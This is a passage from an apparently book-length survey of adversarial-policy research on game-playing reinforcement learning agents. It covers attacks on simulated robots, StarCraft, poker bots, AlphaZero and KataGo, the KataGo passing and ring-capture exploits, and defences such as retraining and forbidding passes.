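The attacks described so far all use a single human-designed objective for every game. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2025 method called ARCS, in which a language model writes several reward functions for a particular game. The attacker trains briefly with each one. A second language model then uses the training statistics to pick the best one, and the first uses that result to write the next batch. In Sumo Humans, the rewards include penalties for tilting and bonuses for destabilizing the opponent.

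ARCS then looks for *critical states*, meaning moments when a bad action costs the victim most. To find them, it trains a switch $\pi_M(s)$ that either leaves the victim's action alone (1) or replaces it with a random one (0). The switch has to reduce the victim's total reward as much as possible while interfering only a limited number of times. Finally, the adversary trains further with an added reward of

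$$(\Delta A - \Delta O)\,(1 - \pi_M)$$

where $\Delta A$ and $\Delta O$ are changes in the victim's action and observation, much like those in the objective of Wu and colleagues. The second factor turns the bonus on only in critical states.

In the finished attack, the adversary uses only its own actions, but finding the critical states during training requires the attacker to override the victim's actions. The attacker can do this with a copy of the victim, but not by only playing against it online. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier adversarial policies. Because the method combines several changes, the higher rates alone don't show which of them helped.

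### Attacks from a bystander

An attacker may not be able to enter the game as the victim's opponent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neutral agents that share the victim's surroundings but take no direct part in its task. These agents resemble Lim and Soh's simulated human, who disturbed a robot from the other side of a road. Peng and colleagues tested them in small StarCraft II battles and in a driving simulator.

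They assumed that the attacker can't see the victim's reward, so they built a new one from ways the victim can fail:

$$R = \sum_j w_j R_j$$

Each $R_j$ measures one kind of failure, such as damage to the victim or delay to its task, and a person sets the weights $w_j$. The neutral agents see only part of the scene, so they can't calculate the weighted total at every step. Instead, a network with memory estimates it from what they see. The network trains on whole games, adjusting its step-by-step estimates until they add up to a final score, which is zero if the victim succeeded and high if it failed.

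In a battle between eight marines on each side, the victims' win rate fell from 95% to 8%. With three victim cars and three hostile cars on a simulated highway, the success rate fell from 100% to 12%, and at an intersection it fell from 72% to 28%. Peng and colleagues also trained neutral agents using the reward from earlier attacks, which is the negative of the victim's own reward. In the marine battle, that lowered the win rate by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 80 for the new reward. On a harder map, where the victims had less room for error, both rewards lowered it by about 90 points.

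The StarCraft victims had trained alongside neutral units that moved at random, so bystanders were not new to them. But a unit can also delay an army just by standing in its way, and without a test like the masked runner, it's hard to tell how much of the damage came from confusion and how much from obstruction. In the driving tests, the hostile cars' moves were legal only in the sense that they used controls the simulator offers. A real driver who used those controls to cause a crash would be breaking the law.

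### Teammates that refuse to cooperate

In a cooperative game, both players receive the same score. If an attacker trains one player to minimize it, the easiest way for that player to do so is to refuse to help or to get in the way. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this *self-sabotage*. The low score isn't evidence about the victim, because no partner could have done better.

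Suppose two people are carrying a table, in a game modelled on one from the paper. They score 1 if they turn the same way and 0 if they don't. One of them, the adversary, can also drop the table, for a score of −1. The victim always turns left. An adversary that only tries to lower the score drops the table, and the victim can't learn anything useful from that. A more informative adversary would turn right, which exposes the victim's habit and would be sensible with a partner who turned right.

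Lauffer and colleagues turn this intuition into a constraint. The adversary may lower the victim's score $U_\nu$ only with a policy that is a best response to *some* partner $\pi'$:

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha} U_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \exists\, \pi' : \pi_\alpha \in \operatorname{BR}(\pi')$$

Dropping the table is never the best choice, so the constraint rules it out. The victim can now secure an average of 0.5 against any rational partner by turning left half the time and right half the time. In a zero-sum game the constraint has no effect, because the most damaging policy is already a best response to the victim.

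Searching directly for policies that satisfy the constraint is difficult, so Lauffer and colleagues developed *Rational Policy Gradient*. It adds a partner called the *manipulator*, which is needed only during training. The adversary learns to get the highest possible score with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns to behave so that what the adversary learns works badly with the victim. The manipulator does this by calculating how a change in its own behaviour would alter the adversary's next learning step. The adversary also plays a small share of its training games with the victim, so that it doesn't fail merely because the victim is unfamiliar.

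The researchers tried this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. In a small kitchen, a victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary. The victim had learned to move around the other cook clockwise and the adversary had learned to go counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way. Either convention would work if both cooks followed it, so the attack reveals a real weakness in the victim.

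The new attack can miss a serious weakness. In another game, two players collect coloured coins and score when their colours match. A self-play victim scored 0.98 in training and 0.96 against the new attack, but a variant of the attack cut its score to 0.16. The variant maximizes *regret*, which is how much less the victim scores than another player trained to work with the same adversary.

Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that training ends in a rational policy. The constraint would also permit sabotage if some partner could block the kitchen so thoroughly that the score was always zero, because every policy would then be a best response to that partner. Their training method probably makes this unlikely, since an adversary that always scores zero with the manipulator has nothing to learn from it.

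### What retraining achieved

Wu and colleagues retrained their victims only on games against the adversary. The victims then beat it more than 95% of the time in both games, but became worse at playing normal opponents. Against a normal opponent, the retrained runner won an average of 16% of its games and the Pong player 41%. Peng and colleagues found a similar trade-off on one StarCraft map, where retraining raised the victims' win rate from 0% to 80% under attack but lowered it from 95% to 35% without an attack.

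Guo and colleagues mostly solved the problem by mixing normal games into the retraining. Their runner avoided losing in 93% of games against the adversary and won 59% against a normal blocker, compared with 60% before retraining. The StarCraft victim even improved against a normal opponent, from 46% to 83%, which is further evidence that it had been learning ordinary good play from its adversary.

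Retraining against a weak attack did not protect victims against a stronger one. A StarCraft victim retrained against the original attack avoided losing in 87% of games against that adversary, but in only 4% against the newer one. Bui and colleagues also used mixed retraining, which raised the runner's win rate against their own adversary from 33% to 88%, but raised the simulated human sumo wrestler's only from 14% to 41%.

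All of these tests used existing adversaries. High scores against old adversaries are weak evidence of safety, as the new attack on Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner showed. Lauffer and colleagues ran a better test by training new attacks against each victim after its training had finished. In the coin game, a victim trained with the regret version of their method scored 0.84 against the regret attack, while the self-play victim scored 0.16.

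Researchers who worked on the attacks of Wu and Guo and their colleagues later developed a defence called PATROL (2023), which its title describes as provable. According to Peng and colleagues, it treats defence as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a policy and the other then responds to it. If the victim commits first, its ideal policy solves

$$\max_{\pi_\nu} \min_{\pi_\alpha} J_\nu(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha)$$

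where $J_\nu$ is the victim's expected reward. A solution gives the victim a guaranteed minimum against every possible adversary, including ones it has never met. Peng and colleagues say that PATROL's theory relies on there being exactly two agents in a zero-sum game, and that its success against their attack also required the defender to know about the attacker's agent in advance.

Peng and colleagues tested PATROL in a StarCraft battle with one marine on each side and a neutral marine as the adversary. Under attack, the victim won 4% of games without PATROL and 82% with it. When they changed the number of adversaries and retrained them, the victim's win rate fell to 38%. This doesn't contradict PATROL's theory, because the proof covers only two-player games. But it makes the guarantee of little use on a public road, where the defender can't control the number of other drivers.

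## AlphaZero and a learned best response

The attacks on simulated robots left it unclear how close the adversaries came to the worst possible opponent, and few of the victims were clearly expert players. Timbers and colleagues addressed both problems in a paper first released in 2020 and published at a conference in 2022. They developed a general way to estimate exploitability, checked it in games where the exact answer is known, and then used it against AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play. KataGo's training follows the same design.

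### Why an exact answer is out of reach

In principle, you can find a best response by working backwards from the end of the game. Let $V(s)$ be the most that the adversary can expect to win from position $s$. At the end of the game, this is just the result. At any earlier position,

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

where $T_\alpha$ is the transition function with the frozen victim inside. The adversary considers each of its moves, averages over the victim's possible replies, and takes the best. The value of the opening position therefore depends on the values of all the positions that can follow, so in the worst case the calculation has to cover the entire game tree. Hidden cards add a further complication, because the adversary has to choose the same action in all situations that look the same to it.

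Researchers have done this for limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The no-limit version, in which players choose how much to bet, has about $10^{160}$ decision points, compared with about $10^{14}$ in the limit version. Game size still limits this kind of measurement today. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports exact exploitability only for mid-sized games and compares agents head to head in larger ones.

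### A shortcut from poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a substitute that requires little computation, called *local best response*. The attacker can't see the opponent's two cards, but it can query the opponent's strategy. It starts by treating all possible pairs of cards as equally likely. After each action by the opponent, it multiplies each pair's probability by the probability that the opponent would take that action with those cards.

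The attacker then looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets again. It estimates the gain from a bet of size $b$ as

$$U(b) = fP + (1-f)\big[w(P+b) - (1-w)(c+b)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the pot, $c$ is the cost of matching the opponent's last bet, $f$ is the chance that the opponent folds, and $w$ is the chance that the attacker has the better hand if the opponent doesn't fold. The attacker takes the action with the highest estimate, or folds if none is positive.

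Because the attacker plays legal poker, its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose the opponent calls every bet and each player has 200 big blinds (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet, and the usual unit for winnings). The best response waits for the last card, then bets everything if it will probably win. It bets in half the hands and wins three quarters of those bets, so it gains an average of 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as its chances pass 50%, before it has seen all the cards, and gains about 34.

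Even this crude attack won heavily against some of the best poker programs of the time. The top three programs in the 2016 computer poker competition had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other in their matches. Lisý and Bowling found that every competition program they tested could be exploited for more than 0.75 big blinds per hand, which is what a player loses by immediately folding every hand.

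However, the estimate depends heavily on how researchers set up the attack. Timbers and colleagues quote results against Slumbot, the runner-up, that range from 0.5 to 4.0 big blinds per hand. The highest figures come from forbidding the attacker to bet in the first two rounds, which limits the harm from its tendency to bet too early. This restriction is specific to poker, and its equivalent in Go isn't obvious.

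### Learning what beats this opponent

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker rule of thumb with a trained network and a deeper search. Their method, *approximate best response*, searches and trains much as KataGo does, with three differences:

1. The adversary guesses any hidden information, such as the victim's cards, using the exact probabilities implied by the victim's policy and its actions so far. Go has no hidden information, so this step drops out.
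2. On the victim's turns in the search tree, the adversary draws a move from the victim's policy instead of looking for the strongest reply.
3. The adversary's networks learn from games against the victim, so the value network estimates the chance of beating that particular player.

Searching with the victim's policy turns a strong game player into an exploiter. Suppose a move loses to one correct reply but wins against everything else, and the victim plays that reply 10% of the time. An ordinary search models a competent opponent, so with enough visits it rates the move as a loss, whereas a search that uses the victim's policy gives it a 90% chance of winning. Wang and colleagues later used a closely related search against KataGo.

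The method requires gray-box access to the victim, meaning access to the move probabilities its policy outputs. An attacker who sees only the victim's moves can estimate these probabilities by training a model to imitate the victim or by querying the victim repeatedly. A poor imitation weakens the attack, but the adversary's win rate against the real victim is still a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is.

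### Tests against known answers

In limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues could compare the learned adversary with both the exact best response and the older poker method. The figures are in big blinds per hand, added up over the two seats:

| Opponent | Exact best response | Learned best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.27 | 2.31 |
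| Plays at random | 8.80 | 7.96 | 5.69 |

The researchers also tried opponents that play sensibly. They ran a standard equilibrium-finding algorithm on seven small games (versions of the bidding game Goofspiel and cut-down maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard) for only ten rounds, so that its policies still had weaknesses. The learned adversary recovered 94.9% to 99.9% of the exact figure.

In Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards, the adversary trained against two players, one that always folds and one produced by seven rounds of the equilibrium algorithm. Their exact exploitabilities are almost the same, at 1 and 1.01, but the adversary took longer to learn to beat the second, so the training curve shows a difference between the players that the final score does not.

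Against Slumbot, the learned adversary won only 1.26 big blinds per hand. Timbers and colleagues present this as a success because local best response wins less when its early betting is unrestricted. But with its early betting restricted, local best response had won 4.0. The comparison isn't exact, since the newer test used a reconstruction of Slumbot. It still suggests that in a very large game the method can miss more than two thirds of the exploitability that a simpler attack has already found. We therefore can't infer from the near-perfect scores in small games how tight the bound is in Go.

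### The attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero at Go. The value network in the standard version had learned to predict the final result, while the other version's had learned from its own estimates 25 moves later. The second version was stronger and won about 77% of the games between them. Both used 800 search visits per move against the adversary. In its own search, the adversary modelled them using only their policy networks, because simulating their full search would have taken hundreds of times as much computation.

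The first attempt won roughly 20% of games against the standard version and 40% against the stronger one. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the stronger program was more exploitable, and warn that developers who compare programs only head to head could release the more vulnerable one. The warning is sensible, but these numbers support it poorly. A true best response wins at least half of its games if it plays both colours equally often, because it could always play perfectly. A win rate of 20% or 40% therefore doesn't show that the victim is exploitable, and the difference between the two rates may only reflect how hard each victim was to learn against.

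The researchers then trained the adversary on a curriculum, starting against AlphaZero with one visit per move and continuing against versions with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. This raised its win rate to "around 90%", although the paper's text doesn't specify how much search the victim used. Wang and colleagues read the accompanying chart as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. The 65% figure is safer to quote for the full program. It corresponds to an average gain of 0.30 per game out of a possible 1, compared with 0.94 for the later attack on KataGo.

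Gleave predicted in 2020 that tree search would make such attacks much harder, and he was partly right. Search lowered this adversary's win rate by 25 percentage points, but the adversary still won most of its games.

We know very little about how the adversary beat AlphaZero. Timbers and colleagues say that a learned best response can help developers find positions where their agent is weak, but their paper doesn't describe any such positions in Go. It also reports no games between the adversary and a third player, so we don't know whether a novice could beat it, as one can beat the program that beats KataGo. The adversary may have tricked AlphaZero, or it may have played good Go that happened to work against this opponent.

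The training budget favours the first explanation. In the standard setup, the adversaries trained for 100,000 learning steps with about 128 chips generating games, while AlphaZero trained for 800,000 steps with 4,000 chips. However, the adversary's chips were a newer model, and the seven-stage curriculum may have taken longer than a standard run. Outsiders can't settle the question by replaying the attack, because the victim is proprietary.

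### How strong was the victim?

That secrecy also makes the victim's strength hard to judge. This copy of AlphaZero never played a human or KataGo, so Wang and colleagues estimated its level through chains of other players. The standard version had been rated against two older Go programs, GnuGo and Pachi, whose approximate human ranks are known. The table converts the results to the Elo scale of a world ranking list on which the top player had 3,845 points:

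| Program used for comparison | Victim's lead in Elo | Victim's estimated rating | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 2,099 | 3,174 | top 300 |
| Pachi, 100,000 steps of search | 1,230 | 3,419 | top 100 |
| Pachi, 10,000 steps of search | 1,868 | 3,813 | just below the world's best |

A fourth chain uses AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, and puts the victim slightly above Lee. The calculation assumes that AlphaGo would have had the same advantage over Lee with one second of thinking time per move, whereas the real match allowed each side two hours plus extra time. AlphaGo would have been weaker with so little time, so this estimate probably overstates the victim's strength.

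None of the chains is reliable. A 2,099-point lead over GnuGo implies that GnuGo would win about one game in 177,000, a rate too low to measure directly. The gap is smallest for the 100,000-step version of Pachi, but Wang and colleagues had to guess its human rank from results on other hardware. In their main text, they describe the victim as at least a top-200 professional and possibly superhuman, which is slightly higher than their own lowest estimate.

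The victim was almost certainly far better at Go than OpenAI's robots were at soccer, but there was still no proof that a clearly superhuman player could lose to an adversarial policy.

### The same measurement in card games

Researchers have since used trained best responses to evaluate agents in other games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports results for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. An adversary that won every round through a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. The trained adversaries won about 1.0 against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later ones. Self-play seems to have made Solly harder to exploit, at least for this kind of adversary.

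*Learning to Beat ByteRL* (Haluška and Schmid, 2024) describes an attack on the leading agent in Legends of Code and Magic, a game in which each player builds a 30-card deck from 120 newly generated cards and then tries to reduce the opponent's health to zero. A team at ByteDance built the agent, ByteRL, and a version for the commercial card game Hearthstone had beaten one of China's top ten players. The team trained ByteRL with a method related to fictitious play and claimed that its latest policy, not just the average of its policies during training, would approach a Nash equilibrium.

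The hidden cards allow about $2^{101}$ possible situations at the start of a battle, too many to compute the exact probabilities that Timbers and colleagues rely on. Haluška and Schmid instead trained a network to imitate ByteRL, using 110,000 of its self-play games, and then improved the copy by reinforcement learning against the original. ByteRL chose the decks for both sides, so the attack concerned only the battle. The final adversary won about 90% of its games, which shows that the finished ByteRL agent was far from an equilibrium, whatever its training method guarantees in theory.

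*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) repeated this attack and then tried it on a new agent that looks ahead. The agent samples possible hands and decks for its opponent, tests plans for its whole turn against each sample, and picks the plan with the best average result. Theorists call this kind of search unsound because it evaluates each sample as if the hidden cards were visible, so Rubin wanted to know whether it made the agent easier to exploit.

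| Victim | Wins against ByteRL | Adversary's final win rate | Adversary's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | about 50% | 90.1% | 97.0% |
| New agent, 16 samples | 50.5% | 61.9% | 65.0% |
| New agent, 64 samples | 56.6% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Two agents that were almost level in direct play differed by 28 percentage points against a trained best response. Because the adversary beat both victims more than half the time, this comparison is better evidence than the AlphaZero one that head-to-head results can hide differences in exploitability.

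The size of the difference is uncertain, though. Rubin trained only one adversary per victim, so chance could explain part of it, as well as the odd result that more samples made the agent easier to beat. The two columns of win rates also come from different settings. In the attack runs, the new agent knew its opponent's exact deck, but in the 50.5% match it did not. Rubin found that knowing the deck raises the agent's win rate against ByteRL to 59.6%, so the agent under attack was probably a somewhat stronger player than ByteRL.

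## KataGo tricked into passing too early

The secrecy around AlphaZero left it unclear how strong the victim was and how the adversary beat it. Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by attacking KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. Its developers have released networks from every stage of its training. KataGo's first published version beat two other open programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, after training that would take a single V100 (a data-centre chip) 513 days. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 games it played against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had at least 15,881 chip-days of training.

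Gleave wrote in a Reddit discussion started in November 2022 that the team had expected KataGo to be one of the hardest programs to break. Their one reason for hope was that Michael Dennis, Gleave's co-author on the robot attacks, had built a Go position that KataGo played badly. Black's stones form several separate columns. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black only has to connect them, and eventually the connected columns surround and capture a large white group. Human players find this easy, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. However, the position looks nothing like one from a normal game, and an adversary has to start from an empty board against an opponent that chooses half of the moves.

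### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues call their training method *victim-play*. It works like KataGo's self-play, except that a frozen KataGo plays one side and the adversary learns only from positions where it is about to move. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

KataGo networks consist of stacked groups of layers called blocks. The adversary's network has 6 blocks and the victim's has 40, so the adversary needs about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position. The adversary starts with random weights because gray-box access doesn't let an attacker copy the victim's weights, and because Wang and colleagues wanted to train it to find weaknesses, not just to become a stronger Go player.

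As with the simulated robots, the adversary starts as a random network and has few early wins to learn from. KataGo's training code helps a little because it also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point, which it can learn even from lost games. The researchers added a curriculum of increasingly strong victims, starting with a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Whenever the adversary won more than half of its games, it moved on to a later network, and after five such steps it faced the strongest one. All of these victims played without search. In a second training run, against a patched KataGo, the curriculum went on to increase the victim's search from 2 visits per move to 131,072.

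Wang and colleagues found that the first victim in the curriculum, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random and passed whenever passing would win. An untrained adversary therefore probably won some games from the start.

### Looking ahead with the victim's policy

During a game, the adversary examines 600 positions per move in a modified tree search. On its own turns in the tree, it chooses moves with the same formula as KataGo, using its own policy and value networks. On the victim's turns, it samples a move from the victim's policy network. Timbers and colleagues had independently trained a similar adversary against AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues call their version *Adversarial MCTS: Sample*. A refined version averages the victim's probabilities over the board's symmetries, as KataGo does by default.

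They also changed how the search averages its value estimates. For a candidate position $c$, the adversary uses

$$\bar V(c) = \frac{\sum_x w(x)\, \hat V(x)}{\sum_x w(x)}$$

where the sums cover $c$ and every position explored below it, and $\hat V(x)$ is the value estimate for position $x$, or the actual result if the game has ended there. The weight $w(x)$ is 1 if the adversary is about to move or the game is over, and 0 if the victim is about to move. Leaving out the victim's turns makes sense because the adversary's network never trained on such positions.

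Suppose the adversary can choose between two moves. A win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0. Move A wins if the victim replies with a particular mistake and loses otherwise. Move B leads to an even position, worth 0.5, whatever the victim replies. The victim's policy network makes the mistake 90% of the time.

An ordinary search expects the correct reply, so it rates A near 0 and plays B. The adversarial search's estimate for A approaches

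$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

and it plays A. Against a perfect opponent that would be a terrible choice, but the adversary has only one opponent to beat.

Sampling this way perfectly models a victim that doesn't search, but it underestimates one that does, because search corrects some of the network's mistakes. If a short search reduces the chance of the mistake from 90% to 20%, move A is worth only 0.2, but the adversary still rates it at 0.9 and plays it.

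The *recursive* variant fixes this by running the victim's own tree search every time the victim is to move in the adversary's tree. In the example, it would estimate A at 0.2 and choose B. However, the computation it needs grows in proportion to the victim's search. If an adversary with 200 visits, about half of them on the victim's turns, faces a victim with 64 visits, it needs about 100 × 64 + 100 = 6,500 network evaluations per move, compared with 200 for the sampling version. Training would have required a similar increase in computation, so Wang and colleagues trained with the sampling version and used the recursive one only in some test games.

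A compromise that takes less compute is to simulate a small part of the victim's search. The researchers tried this on five positions where a later adversary had been winning against KataGo at a million visits per move and then made a losing mistake. The adversary found a correct move in two of the positions with 10 simulated visits for the victim, in three with 100, and in all five with 100,000. The sampling search had failed in all five, so the recursive search could only do better there, and the test doesn't show how often it would do worse elsewhere. In 48-game matches between a weaker adversary and KataGo at 8,192 visits, the adversary's win rate also tended to rise with the number of simulated visits, though unevenly.

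### A pass that loses the game

The first adversary this training produced takes territory in one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters weak stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could capture most of those stones and win easily, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and the computer scores the board as it stands.

A made-up position with realistic numbers shows how the game is scored. The adversary, playing Black, has 28 stones enclosing 85 empty points in its corner, and 20 stones scattered elsewhere. KataGo has 47 stones loosely surrounding the other 181 empty points. Those points connect to stones of both colours, so they count for neither player.

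| | Computer's count | Count after removing the scattered stones |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary (Black) | 28 + 85 + 20 = 133 | 28 + 85 = 113 |
| KataGo (White, with 6.5 bonus points) | 47 + 6.5 = 53.5 | 47 + 20 + 181 + 6.5 = 254.5 |
| Result | adversary wins by 79.5 | KataGo wins by 141.5 |

Against KataGo without search, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games, or 99.9%. It trained on about 92,000 games, compared with some 57 million for KataGo, and its training took 20.4 chip-days of computation, or 0.13% of KataGo's. The researcher who later beat the ring-capturing adversary as a novice also beat this one easily as both Black and White, so the adversary hadn't become a strong Go player.

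As the adversary trained against later networks, it became specialized to them, and its win rate against the first network in the curriculum fell to about 22%.

### Why the network gets it so wrong

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost 247 after passing and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move in each game, its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

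A neural network can judge these positions correctly. Shortly before the end of the game, the adversary's much smaller network predicted the score with a typical error of less than 2 points, while KataGo's typical error was about 223 points. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudges the positions because they are very different from those in its self-play games. The adversary's network had trained on thousands of games like these, which fits this explanation.

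The researchers also tested whether the adversary's strategy was more sophisticated than it sounds by writing four simple programs for comparison: one plays random moves, one plays random moves as close to the edge as possible, one fills the board in a spiral, and one mirrors KataGo's moves across a diagonal. The edge player did best, winning 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. But the simple programs usually won because of White's bonus points, and they almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

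One of the researchers, a Go player weaker than 20 kyu, tried to copy the adversary by hand but couldn't beat KataGo at the settings used in the experiments. He beat a KataGo bot on a public server by 18.5 points, but that bot was set to pass more readily to please human opponents. Taking a corner and scattering a few stones is evidently not enough to beat KataGo at the experimental settings. The exact arrangement of the stones may matter, but nobody has identified which features make the network pass.

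### A little search stops it

The exploit almost disappears when KataGo searches enough before each move. At 8 visits per move, the sampling adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and giving the adversary more visits of its own didn't help. The recursive variant won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and neither version could exploit KataGo at 32 visits or more. FAR AI, where several of the researchers work, puts the limit at about 8 visits on its page *Adversarial policies in Go*.

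Search helps because it can reach the end of the game. If the search tree includes KataGo passing and the opponent passing in reply, the program can score the final position by the rules, which shows a loss, instead of relying on its value network's estimate. At very low visit counts, the search may never examine the opponent's pass, because the policy network assigns it a low probability.

The first version of the paper reported a higher win rate, above 50% against KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman" (64 visits). KataGo's creator, David Wu, tried to reproduce the result and couldn't, according to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. Wu reportedly found that the policy network did make the losing pass, but that even a tiny amount of search prevented it. Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer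 to those of real matches, and the lower figures above come from the revised paper. They still differ from Wu's reported finding, as the recursive adversary won most games at 8 visits, but both sides now agree that a modest search is enough to prevent the losing pass.

Wu also objected on Reddit to calling KataGo near-superhuman at 64 visits. He argued that this rating comes from ordinary games and that there is no reason to expect the same strength in positions very unlike those in its training.

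KataGo's developers have since changed how its search handles passes. *Various bugfixes for search and training*, the notes for version 1.12.4, describes a "crude hack" for positions that the network badly misjudges. If the search tried a pass in such a position, the opponent's pass in reply could stop the search from finding the right evaluation, or greatly slow it down. The same release made the search take more account of whether the rules require players to capture dead stones before the game ends. The notes present both changes as a response to a rare oddity discovered within the previous week or two, and don't mention the attack.

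### Did KataGo really lose?

Many Go players thought the adversary had won on a technicality, because KataGo would win by a huge margin if the scattered stones were removed. Hecate He (2022), in a report for the technology site Synced, noted the argument that the tactic would lead to devastating losses under more common rules. Nobody disputes this. The researchers used computer rules because a program can't automatically score a game whose result depends on the players' agreement.

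A more serious objection was that KataGo had been trained under different rules from the ones used to judge it. Its developers had used Tromp and Taylor's rules with one modification, which lets players leave dead stones uncaptured inside their own pass-alive territory. If that exception covered the scattered stones, KataGo would have been right to pass under its training rules. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player, made a similar argument on Reddit.

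Gleave replied that the exception didn't apply because KataGo's groups in these games weren't pass-alive. An opponent with unlimited free moves could have surrounded and captured them, so the adversary would also have won under the rules used in training. Gleave added that KataGo's network receives each game's rules as input, and that the researchers had switched off the option that makes it pass early for the convenience of human opponents. Pelrine concluded that the attack exploited more than a quirk of the rules, and he later joined the team.

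On LessWrong, one Go player made the same objection and withdrew it after looking up the definition of pass-alive. Another commenter pointed out that KataGo stops passing in these positions when it searches more, which suggested that a mismatch in the rules wasn't the whole explanation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search scores finished games by the rules in force and could have caught the mistake even if the network had learned different rules. Gleave's point about pass-alive territory answers the objection better.

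The two sides still disagreed about whether KataGo had been "trained to avoid" the losing pass. One of the paper's authors said it had, because training teaches the network to imitate its own tree search, and the search shows that the pass loses. A commenter answered that such positions may be so rare in self-play that the network had little chance to learn from them. A Reddit user suggested that they might be rare because, if the search can refute the trick during training, neither player gains by trying it, so the refutation never enters the training data.

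That explanation seems plausible, but the failure is still a weakness. An adversarial policy works by finding situations that training covered badly, and the same explanation could apply to the runner that fell over in front of a writhing blocker.

Another complaint was that KataGo without search isn't really KataGo. The policy network's job is to suggest moves for the search to check, and Wu said that programs in serious matches typically use millions of visits per move. Gleave responded that bots without search play on public servers and regularly beat strong humans, and that some other game-playing systems use only a policy network. Both points are fair. The attack found a real flaw in a network that plays at a professional level, but the flaw would affect few KataGo users.

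### Forbidding the pass

Wang and colleagues wrote the obvious defence directly into KataGo's code. After the tree search finishes, the program removes passing from its options unless it has no legal moves left or all of them are inside its own pass-alive territory, where playing on can't change the result. KataGo already had an algorithm for identifying such territory, based on a method David Benson published in 1976.

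The adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the defended KataGo. Blocking only the pass reversed the result, which confirms that passing had caused KataGo's earlier losses.

The defence makes KataGo slightly weaker. Against the original KataGo, the defended version won 45.6% of games when neither side searched and 46.1% when both used 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues call the two roughly equal, and the difference is about 30 Elo points. The defence also makes games longer, which may be a bigger drawback for human opponents. In an early version of the experiment, the average game against the adversary grew from 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game, because the defended KataGo keeps playing long after the result is clear.

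The patch also depends on knowing the game well. Someone had to recognize that passing was the problem, and Go happens to have an efficient test for when a pass is safe. A domain people understand less well might have no such test.

Forbidding most passes created a new weakness in *seki*, positions where groups of both colours share their last few liberties and whoever plays there first gets captured. Both players should leave a seki alone, which at the end of the game means passing.

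Wang and colleagues give an example in which Black is ahead and the only unsettled area is a seki in one corner, with two empty points. If Black plays on either point, White takes the other and captures Black's stones. The original KataGo, with 128 visits, passes as Black and wins by 8.5 points. The defended version isn't allowed to pass because it still has legal moves outside its pass-alive territory, so it plays into the corner, loses its stones there and loses the game by 25.5 points.

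The researchers discovered this problem by training another adversary against the defended KataGo, this time starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. The adversary learned to repeatedly set up seki positions and wait for KataGo to destroy its own stones. The same adversary lost to the original KataGo, which can pass.

Once an adversary has found an easy way to win, further training does little to push it towards another. FAR AI explains that the team used the defence to force the adversary to learn a more interesting attack. Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary from random weights against the defended KataGo, and it learned to capture large ring-shaped groups of stones. This attack also worked against KataGo without the defence.

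## KataGo losing ring-shaped groups of stones

The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against the patched KataGo can't win by getting it to pass, so it wins by capturing one very large group, usually in a game it has been losing badly. Captured stones come off the board under any rules, so the complaint that the earlier adversary had won on a technicality doesn't apply here.

### One game in stages

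Kellin Pelrine, who had questioned the passing attack and later joined the team, analysed a typical game, and FAR AI has published the record. KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman, and the adversary plays White with 600.

The adversary opens poorly. By move 10, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would have a large advantage from there. At move 20, the adversary starts to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board that any player would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, and KataGo takes control of the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's control of the centre helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong there that it often doesn't respond to the adversary's moves in that area.

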